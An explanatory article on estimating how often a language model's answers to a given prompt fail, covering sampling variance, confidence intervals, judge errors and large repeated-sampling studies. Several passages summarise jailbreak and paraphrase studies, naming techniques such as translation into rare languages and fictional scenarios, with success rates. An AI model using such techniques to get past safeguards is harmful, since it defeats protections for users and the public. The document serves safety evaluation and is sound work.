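# Estimating rare failure probabilities for individual prompts from few model samples

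## What it means for a prompt to have a failure probability

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually gives different answers to the same prompt. Most of the answers may be harmless while one in a thousand, or one in a million, contains something the developer meant to prevent, such as usable instructions for a crime or a command that deletes a customer's files. A prompt's failure probability is the chance that a single answer to it fails in this way. Developers and outside evaluators want to know this probability before many people use a model. They usually have to estimate it from few answers, because each answer takes computing time and a person or program has to check it. Most of the estimation methods come from older fields, such as survey statistics and the simulation of rare losses in finance.

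### How one prompt produces different answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the process in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs. The model reads the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's prompt and any answer text written so far, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token i with score z_i the probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature setting. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer ends.

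T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the token probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the last one denies the customer's request. Denial has probability 0.001 at temperature 0.5, 0.019 at temperature 1 and 0.079 at temperature 2. If denial counts as a failure, the model fails about a hundred times as often at temperature 2 as at temperature 0.5, with the same scores.

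Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some cut-off, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. With a cut-off of 0.9 and temperature 1, the denial in the example cannot happen.

Every later score depends on the tokens already chosen, so one different token can send the whole answer elsewhere. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each. An automatic grader labelled every answer a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the label varied among the five answers for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 23.6% at temperature 1. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers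 and three full ones. (Those twenty answers mix all four temperatures, so three in twenty is not an estimate of the failure probability at any one of them.)

The evidence is mixed on whether failures become more common as the temperature rises. Larsen found the lowest rate of compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, possibly because sampling at higher temperatures produces less coherent text. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a small but consistent increase in harmfulness at the higher of two temperatures for fine-tuned Llama models. The mathematics also gives reason to doubt a simple relationship, because applying temperature at each token is different from flattening the distribution over whole answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy model in which the overall randomness of the output does not rise steadily with temperature. An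 estimate made at one temperature therefore can't be carried over to another.

At temperature 0, the program normally takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, each prompt then has only one answer, so its failure probability is either 0 or 1. In practice, the answers of hosted models still vary a little. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This shifts the scores slightly, which can change the token chosen when the top two scores are close. In a demonstration with a single prompt, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's greedy answer changed from the 58th token on when the prompt ran in a batch of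 eight, but not when it ran in three larger batches. The demonstration shows that batch size can change an answer, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Evaluators cannot set the temperature for 33 of the 205 models catalogued in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward.

### The definition

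The failure probability of a prompt c is

p(c) = P(judge labels the answer a failure | prompt c, model, settings).

The judge that assigns the label can be a program, another model or a person. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call a prompt's failure probability its query-risk. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, define the same probability for any event that a yes-or-no test can detect in an answer.

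If the judge always gives the same answer the same label, p(c) is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers it would label "failure". There are too many possible answers to compute this sum directly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of just twenty tokens. Evaluators therefore draw samples, each of which is one complete answer, and count the failures. The raw rate is the number of failures divided by the number of samples.

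For a given model, prompt, judge and group of settings, p(c) is a fixed but unknown number. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that repeated attempts randomise the outcome but not the underlying probability. Because p(c) belongs to the whole combination, a new model version has its own p(c), and so does the old version under a new system prompt.

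The failure probability also depends on the judge. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores harm in steps of 0.25, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would define a different probability. When Larsen used a different model to judge the same twenty Llama answers per prompt, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 32% to 27.3%. A judge may also be random, so that it can label the same answer differently on different occasions. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that the probability then describes the entire evaluation pipeline, including the judge. Judges also make mistakes, which distort the failure count most when true failures are rare.

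*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates components that shrink as an evaluator averages over more test items, wordings or repetitions from choices such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. More sampling does not remove the effect of these choices. For example, a million samples at temperature 1 do not measure the failure probability at temperature 0.5.

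### Which prompt arrives, and which answer the model draws

In ordinary use, chance affects both which prompt a user sends, with some prompts far more dangerous than others, and which answer the model draws. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from prompts data noise and the variation from answers prediction noise, building on a split that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had brought to language models from standard statistics. Rewording a question counts as data noise, because a paraphrase is a new prompt with its own p(c). *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that, on a test of truthfulness, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when the same question was worded differently.

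Evaluations commonly report an average over prompts, which combines the two kinds of chance. For example, suppose model A fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt, while model B fails half the time on two prompts in every thousand and never fails on the rest. Both models have an average failure probability of 0.001.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
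| Chance of at least one failure in ten answers to its worst prompt | 1% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate if its worst prompts grow to a tenth of all traffic | 0.001 | 0.05 |

These models have the same average failure rate, but an evaluator would want to treat them very differently. Anyone who finds one of Model B's bad prompts can make it fail almost whenever they want, and a change in what users ask for could raise its failure rate fiftyfold. However, its developer only has to fix its behavior on a few kinds of prompt.

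An evaluator needs repeated answers to the same prompt to detect that Model B's failures cluster. Suppose the evaluator draws M prompts at random and samples N answers to each. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the observed average as (τ² + s²/N)/M, where τ² is the variance of p(c) across prompts and s² is the average of p(c)(1 − p(c)). For Model A, τ² is zero and s² is 0.000999. For Model B, τ² is 0.000499 and s² is 0.0005. With one answer per prompt, the two terms add up to 0.000999 for both models, and the whole distribution of failure counts is the same however many prompts the evaluator tries.

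Repeated answers can't replace more prompts, though. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as if from 400 separate tasks gave a standard error (the typical error in the average) of 0.025, when the correct figure was 0.073.

Averages can hide changes on individual tasks in real evaluations as well. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computer interfaces, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had different results in the two runs. Larsen's prompts also varied widely in how consistently their answers were labeled. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label for 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material, but for none of the fifteen about self-harm.

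### Why very small probabilities matter

If people use a model n times and each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is n × p. With p = 0.000001 and a million uses a day:

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 expected failure a day, or about 365 a year.

Angell and colleagues discuss the same case in a footnote, but they treat the expected number of failures as if it were also the chance of at least one. That chance is about 63% on any given day, because some days have two or three failures and others have none. When prompts differ, the expected total is the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so forecasting failures in deployment requires knowing what people will ask. Yang and colleagues consider agents that act for long stretches without supervision, perhaps for a billion users, where even a rate of one failure in a billion runs would lead to repeated failures. For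 a single destructive and irreversible action, an expected count well below one may already be too high.

If a prompt fails with probability p, an evaluator needs 1/p samples on average to see one failure, or about a million samples for a one-in-a-million failure.

### How good an estimate is

The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over many repetitions of the experiment and the true value. The raw rate has no bias, but quantities computed from it can be biased. Suppose a model fails half the time on some prompt, and an evaluator wants the chance that two answers in a row fail, which is 0.25. Squaring the raw rate from two samples gives 0, 0.25 or 1, and the average over many repetitions is 0.375. Milletarì and Kundu describe the same upward bias in estimates of the chance of repeated success.

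Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. For a prompt with p(c) = 0.001 and 100 samples, the raw rate will be 0 about 90% of the time and 0.01 or more otherwise. Its average over repeated sets of samples is exactly 0.001, although no single estimate can equal that value. Using the average over a large group of prompts instead of the prompt's own results would give much less scatter, but it would introduce bias for every prompt whose failure probability differs from the group average. Much of the work on small samples consists of trading bias against variance.

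A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a raw rate of 0.001 and a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018 by a standard exact method. (Angell and colleagues use this example too, with the upper end misprinted.)

A 95% credible interval has a more direct interpretation. Given the data and a prior, which describes how plausible each value seemed beforehand, the true value lies in the interval with 95% probability. Kher and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, as the prior for each prompt. If the prior treats every value as equally plausible, one failure in ten samples gives a 95% credible interval from about 2% to 41%, with an average of 17%. If the prior instead expects about one failure in a hundred answers,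 the same data can give an average of about 2%. With so few samples, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value, and the method is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated level. A common textbook interval, the raw rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, has poor coverage for rare failures. For the prompt with p(c) = 0.001 and 100 samples, about nine experiments in ten show no failure. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which misses the true value. Coverage is therefore roughly 10%, not the stated 95%. Milletarì and Kundu warn more generally that an estimated error of zero does not establish a probability of zero. Better methods put an upper bound above zero on p(c) even after no failures.

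### The estimation problem

An evaluator has M prompts, c_1 to c_M, with M perhaps in the hundreds or thousands. Each prompt c_i has its own unknown failure probability p_i. The evaluator can draw only n samples per prompt, often ten or a hundred, and observes x_i failures, where x_i follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p_i. The task is to estimate every p_i, with intervals that have their stated coverage, when most of the x_i are zero.

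Suppose there are a thousand prompts, each with a true failure probability of 0.001, and ten samples for each. About 990 prompts will show no failures and get a raw rate of 0. The other ten or so will show one failure and get a raw rate of 0.1, a hundred times too high. The average of these rates will be near 0.001, but every individual estimate will be wrong.

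## What can be learned by counting failures

The raw rate, k failures in n answers, has no bias, but its typical error can be much larger than the failure probability p itself. The variance of the raw rate is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the variance, divided by p, gives the relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the true value:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

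When failures are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so the relative error is approximately one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 expected failures, which at p = 0.0001 means about a million answers to a single prompt. At the same failure rate, an error of 50% takes four expected failures, or about 40,000 answers, and 100 answers give an error of 1,000%. Even the 10,000 answers per prompt that Angell and colleagues drew leave a relative error of 32% at p = 0.001 and 100% at p = 0.0001.

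### Upper bounds after zero failures

In a small evaluation most prompts show no failures at all. That result still rules out large failure probabilities. A prompt with failure probability p gives n clean answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of n independent samples fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is the value that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any larger p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

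| Clean answers | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Twenty answers without a failure can be enough if the tolerance is loose. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a procedure for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms on 20 components. Its upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.1391, below the tolerance of 0.20 that it set beforehand. Safety evaluations usually need much tighter bounds and often use fewer samples. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three answers. For any one of those pairs, three answers rule out only failure probabilities above 63%.

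A clean result is also weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, one with a failure probability twice the other's. Observing n clean answers multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by ((1 − p_worse)/(1 − p_better))^n. Kaur applies the formula to a benchmark of 520 prompts with one answer each, but the arithmetic is the same for 520 answers to one prompt. If the two failure probabilities are 0.01 and 0.005, 520 clean answers multiply the odds of the worse hypothesis by about 0.07. If they are 0.001 and 0.0005, the factor is 0.77 after 520 clean answers and 0.99 after twenty, which barely changes the odds.

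A single failure can support either the higher or the lower of two candidate failure probabilities, depending on which two are compared. One failure in 520 answers favours 0.001 over 0.0005, but it favours 0.005 over 0.01, because a prompt with a failure probability of 0.01 would fail about five times on average.

Requiring a clean run also rejects many prompts that are good enough. An evaluator who wants to show that p is below 0.01 needs 299 clean answers. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a prompt with a true failure probability of 0.005, half the tolerance, would pass this test only 22% of the time. To pass reliably, a prompt needs a failure probability far below the tolerance.

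### Intervals for small counts

The textbook normal interval, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), shrinks to a single point after zero failures because it estimates the error as if the observed rate r were the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives an example from a real 20-question test of tool use, where some models' intervals collapsed to a point and others extended outside the range from 0 to 1.

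Three other intervals avoid the collapse. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every p for which the probability of k or fewer failures and the probability of k or more failures are both at least 2.5%. The Wilson interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the raw rate, but it computes the standard error from the candidate p. The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval whose prior acts like half a failure and half a success, so the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½.

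| 95% interval | 0 failures in 20 | 1 failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 11.7% | 0.5% to 21.1% |

(For zero failures, the Jeffreys interval sets its lower end to 0 by convention. The Clopper-Pearson upper end is 16.8%, higher than the 13.9% above, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.)

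Recent work on language-model evaluation mostly favours Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues also found the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, also found that the normal interval was among the least accurate and that Wilson and Clopper-Pearson were better.

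Neither simulation provides much evidence about rare failures. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one in a hundred lay below 0.01, and Anglin's ran from 0.5 to 0.95. For small p, a 95% Wilson interval can contain the true value noticeably less than 95% of the time. With 20 answers and a true p just under 0.9%, a single failure puts the interval's lower end above p, and coverage falls to about 84%. The Jeffreys interval's coverage drops to about 90% when p is just under 0.5%. Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, which makes it the safer choice for a single prompt that rarely fails. The choice of interval still matters much less than the sample size, since all three intervals extend above 10% after twenty answers without a failure.

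### Ranking many prompts

An evaluator with many prompts usually wants to know which ones are worst. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have p = 0.01 and each gets 20 answers. Each prompt has a 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, chance of at least one failure. On average, 818 prompts will have no failures, 165 will have one, 16 will have two and one will have three or more. The raw rates will range from 0% to about 15%, although all the prompts are equally likely to fail. If the evaluator drew 20 new answers to each of the 182 prompts that had failed, only about 33 would fail again.

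This noise can hide real differences between prompts. Suppose ten of the thousand prompts actually have p = 0.1. About six of those ten would show two or more failures, but so would about 17 of the ordinary prompts. Most of the prompts at the top of the ranking would still be there by luck.

Intervals don't solve the problem, because their stated coverage doesn't hold for prompts selected after they show a failure. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a failure probability of p = 0.001, and the model answers each one 20 times. About 20 prompts will show a failure. For each of these, the Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals all lie entirely above the true value. The intervals contain the true value for the other 980 or so, so overall coverage is about 98%, but coverage is zero among the prompts that an evaluator would look at. Drawing new answers for the selected prompts, and estimating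 their failure rates from those answers alone, removes this selection effect. Pooling information across prompts, which a later section covers, is another remedy.

A similar problem arises when the results are clean, meaning no failures were observed. If an evaluator wants the upper bounds on all 1,000 prompts to hold at once with 95% confidence, a standard correction divides the permitted 5% error among the prompts. This raises the bound after 20 clean answers for each prompt from 13.9% to 39%. If all 20,000 answers are clean, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the prompts' average failure probability is below 0.015%. But that average is compatible with 999 prompts that never fail and one that fails 13.9% of the time, so testing the extra prompts reveals almost nothing more about the worst one.

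### Checking that the samples are independent

These formulas all assume that the answers are independent draws from the same distribution. Software can break this assumption without the evaluator noticing. For example, some systems cache answers and return the stored text when a request is repeated. Twenty copies of one clean answer count as a single draw, so the 95% upper bound on p is 95%, not the 13.9% that twenty independent clean answers would give. Reusing one random seed for every call can have the same effect.

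Repeated calls at temperature 0 raise a different problem, because the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the answers gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the numerical routines with versions whose results did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

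The differences between those 80 texts came from the server's changing load, not from random draws from the model's token probabilities. A count of failures at temperature 0 therefore measures how often the answer fails under the mix of loads during the test. Calls sent in one burst may run under similar loads, and the mix may differ between a busy afternoon and a quiet night. The amount of variation also depends on the model. Larsen found that five greedy answers to the same prompt were all identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

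At temperature 0, most failure probabilities also become 0 or 1, which makes repetition less useful and widens the differences between prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an example from Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the variance of an estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4.

A model may ignore the temperature an evaluator sets without giving any warning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. An evaluator who requests temperature 0 from that model is therefore sampling at some default temperature.

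Counting the distinct texts among the answers is an easy first check that the draws are independent. Long answers at temperature 1 should almost never match word for word, so twenty calls that return only three distinct texts suggest a cache, a fixed seed or greedy decoding. But a model with a stock refusal sentence can repeat it in independent draws, and the 80 Feynman answers were distinct even though they were not ordinary random samples. It also helps to look at where the texts first differ, and to repeat part of the test at another time to see whether the failure count changes.

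### How judge errors limit counting

Even with independent answers, the evaluator counts the judge's flags and not the failures themselves. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it leaves alone. Suppose p = 0.0001, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. A million answers would give, on average:

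| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 safe answers | 1,000 | 998,900 |

Of the 1,090 flags, 1,000 (about 92%) are false. The flag rate is 0.00109, eleven times the true failure probability. More samples would narrow the interval around the flag rate without correcting this error.

False flags distort the results even more when the evaluator counts a prompt as failing if any of its answers fails. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its mistakes are independent, it would mark 39.5% of perfectly safe prompts as failures after 50 answers each. With the better judge in the table, 10,000 answers per prompt would produce at least one false flag for practically every prompt.

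Judge errors matter less when no answers are flagged. False flags can only raise the count, so the evaluator only has to correct for missed failures, by dividing the upper bound on the failure probability by the judge's sensitivity. With 2,000 unflagged answers and a sensitivity of 90%, the bound is 0.17%, compared with 0.15% for a perfect judge.

### Correcting the count

Statisticians have a standard correction for judge errors, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges. An answer gets a flag either because it is a failure and the judge catches it, or because it is safe and the judge makes a mistake. The flag rate q is therefore

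q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this is (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899, which recovers 0.0001. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one changes the result a lot. If the evaluator had measured the judge's false-flag rate as 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the corrected failure probability would be slightly below zero. A measurement of 0.0009 would give 0.0002, twice the true value.

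Measuring the false-flag rate precisely enough is itself a rare-event problem. By the rule of three, a judge that makes no mistakes on 1,000 hand-checked safe answers could still have a false-flag rate of 0.3%, thirty times the failure probability in the example. To keep this source of error to 10% of p, people would have to check about twelve million safe answers. The evaluator would also need about thirteen million answers from the model, compared with one million if the judge were perfect.

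Published uses of the correction have had the same problem at much higher failure rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. For films, it estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge that correctly cleared 91 of 94 negative examples. Its correction works only when the judge flags at least 3.2% of cases, and the study sets the corrected rate to zero when the flag rate is lower.

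Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies how the correction performs with a poor judge. The denominator of the correction, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random, and the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². The corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the raw one. A high J doesn't prevent this when failures are rare. In the example above, J is 0.9 and the correction is still close to useless.

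Fiedler also found that a judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it grades. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. An evaluator therefore can't safely measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another.

When failures are very rare, it usually takes less work to have people check the flagged answers. In the example, they would read 1,090 of the million answers. If they are accurate, they will remove the false flags and leave 90 real failures, so the estimate will be 10% too low. The evaluator will still be uncertain how many failures the judge misses, but can study this on a collection of known failures.

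### How far results move with the judge

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters for jailbreaks, which are altered prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One judge looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, another was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a Qwen3 model with written scoring instructions. Jailbreaks that translated the request into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The phrase check had counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. (The three procedures also differed in how they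 chose among several answers to a request, so the gap isn't entirely due to the judges.)

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, sampling 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8. When they had sampled only one answer per request, none of the three judges had found a failure. With 100 answers, the judges found at least one apparent failure for 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests, depending on the judge. One of the researchers estimated 42% from a rough reading.

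These figures are shares of requests, not failure probabilities. If every request had the same p, a share of 50% would correspond to a p of only about 0.7% per answer. The share would also be about 50% with no real failures if a judge scored all 100 answers and wrongly flagged 0.7% of safe ones. The main evidence that many of the failures were real is therefore the manual reading, which the researchers describe as informal and subjective.

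The number of attempts can also change which of two jailbreaks looks more effective. On the model Vicuna, a jailbreak that used a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request and on 66% with five. A rewriting method succeeded on 16% with one search and on 64% with five separate searches. The rewriting method therefore looks better only when it gets five searches and the fictional scenario gets one answer.

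Two judges can agree on most answers and still disagree about which ones are failures. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 answers as refusal, partial answer or full compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, and most of those were refusals. One judge labeled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and the other labeled 8.3%. Of the answers that received this label from at least one judge, only 41% received it from both.

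Larsen also measured how often a judge gives different labels to word-for-word identical answers. One judge did so for 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. This judge ran at temperature 1, which probably explains some of the inconsistency. Even the lower rate is far above a failure probability of 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority label removes only the random part of the error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models, ten times per answer, whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. A model's ten verdicts on an answer were usually nearly unanimous, even when they were wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, N verdicts carry as much information as N/(1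 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. On the easier set of questions, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Ignoring this correlation made the researchers' estimates of judge error badly overconfident. When their model treated the ten verdicts as independent, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of judge, instructions and question set. A model that allowed for correlation covered that value about 90% of the time on the easier questions, with intervals roughly twelve times as wide, but only 57% of the time on the harder ones. The judges were checking whether answers were correct, so the exact correlations may not carry over to spotting harm. But a judge that consistently mistakes one kind of safe answer for a failure will repeat the error on every reading,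 and a prompt that tends to produce such answers can have a high flag rate even when its failure probability is close to zero.

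## What thousands of samples per prompt have shown

Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five open models and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model at temperature 1, for a total of 15.65 million answers. The requests contained no jailbreaks and came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The benchmark's own judge model scored every answer. For comparison, each model also gave one greedy answer per request.

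| Model | Requests flagged on one greedy answer | Requests flagged at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is roughly the share of requests that fail more often than once in 10,000 answers, not a failure rate.

The models' safety ranking depended on how many times each request was sampled. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer flagged requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and more after that. This suggests that Qwen has more requests with failure probabilities above about one in 1,000, while Llama has more between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

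### Could judge errors explain the result?

If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if the model never failed, which is almost exactly Qwen's figure.

The judge's published accuracy does not rule this out. Souly and colleagues report that the judge gave an average score of 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1, to answers that people had rated completely harmless. With that average, up to 4.7% of harmless answers could still count as failures at Angell and colleagues' cut-off of 0.75. Even an error rate hundreds of times smaller would matter here.

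The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is better evidence. Suppose every flag on Olmo's answers was false, and the judge was equally likely to err on any safe answer. Its false-flag rate would then be about one in 50,000. If it errs no more often on the other models' answers, at most about 18% of their requests would receive a false flag. After allowing for that many, at least 68% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 56% of those to Qwen would have produced a real failure. For Phi-4 this lower bound is only 11%, so judge errors could explain much of its result.

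This argument assumes that the judge is as accurate on Llama's answers as on Olmo's, which may well be false. Fiedler found large differences in one judge's accuracy between models. A judge has less to misread when a model refuses in one stock sentence than when it gives a long, hedged answer. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a test of harmfulness judges, found that prompted language models tend to overrate the harmfulness of answers that promise a step-by-step guide but don't provide one. The StrongREJECT judge is a fine-tuned model, so it may be less prone to this error. Having people read the flagged answers, especially for requests with only one or two flags, would be a more direct check.

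### Greedy and sampled answers

The table compares two kinds of decoding as well as two sample sizes, and a greedy answer can be safer or less safe than a typical random one. A cleaner baseline would be one random answer per request at temperature 1. The expected share of flagged requests would then equal the average failure probability, and any further rise would come only from taking more samples.

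Random answers showed more of the unwanted behavior than greedy answers in one study and less in another. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, drew 1,024 random answers to a single harmful request from each of three open models. On all three, the average toxicity of these answers was higher than that of the greedy answer. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) instead measured how often models reproduce passages from their training data. One greedy answer per passage recovered more passages than one random answer did, and most random sampling methods needed about 3 to 20 tries to overtake it.

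A greedy answer without a failure is weak evidence that random answers won't fail. Scholten and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model seemed to have forgotten them when it answered greedily, but its random answers still contained some of the correct names and facts. According to *Leak@k* (2025), most tests of this kind of forgetting still use greedy decoding.

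### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a request affects its failure probability. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each of 313 requests, but it refused for four of them, leaving 309. They then estimated the failure probabilities by importance sampling, which draws answers from a model altered to fail more often and corrects for the alteration. The figures are therefore estimates, not direct counts of the original models' failures.

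Rewording the prompts changed many estimates by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Qwen's rose from 0.0002 to 0.45.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance, so it is important to check it with new samples. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests and drew 100 new answers from each model for the original wording and for the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one flagged answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

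The new answers confirm that many of the worst paraphrases fail often. The lowest estimates for the original wordings, one of which was five in a trillion, are too small to check by sampling. Some paraphrases also changed the request a little. One published example drops the second of two questions, and another leaves out the user's admission that they want to trick a shop into a refund.

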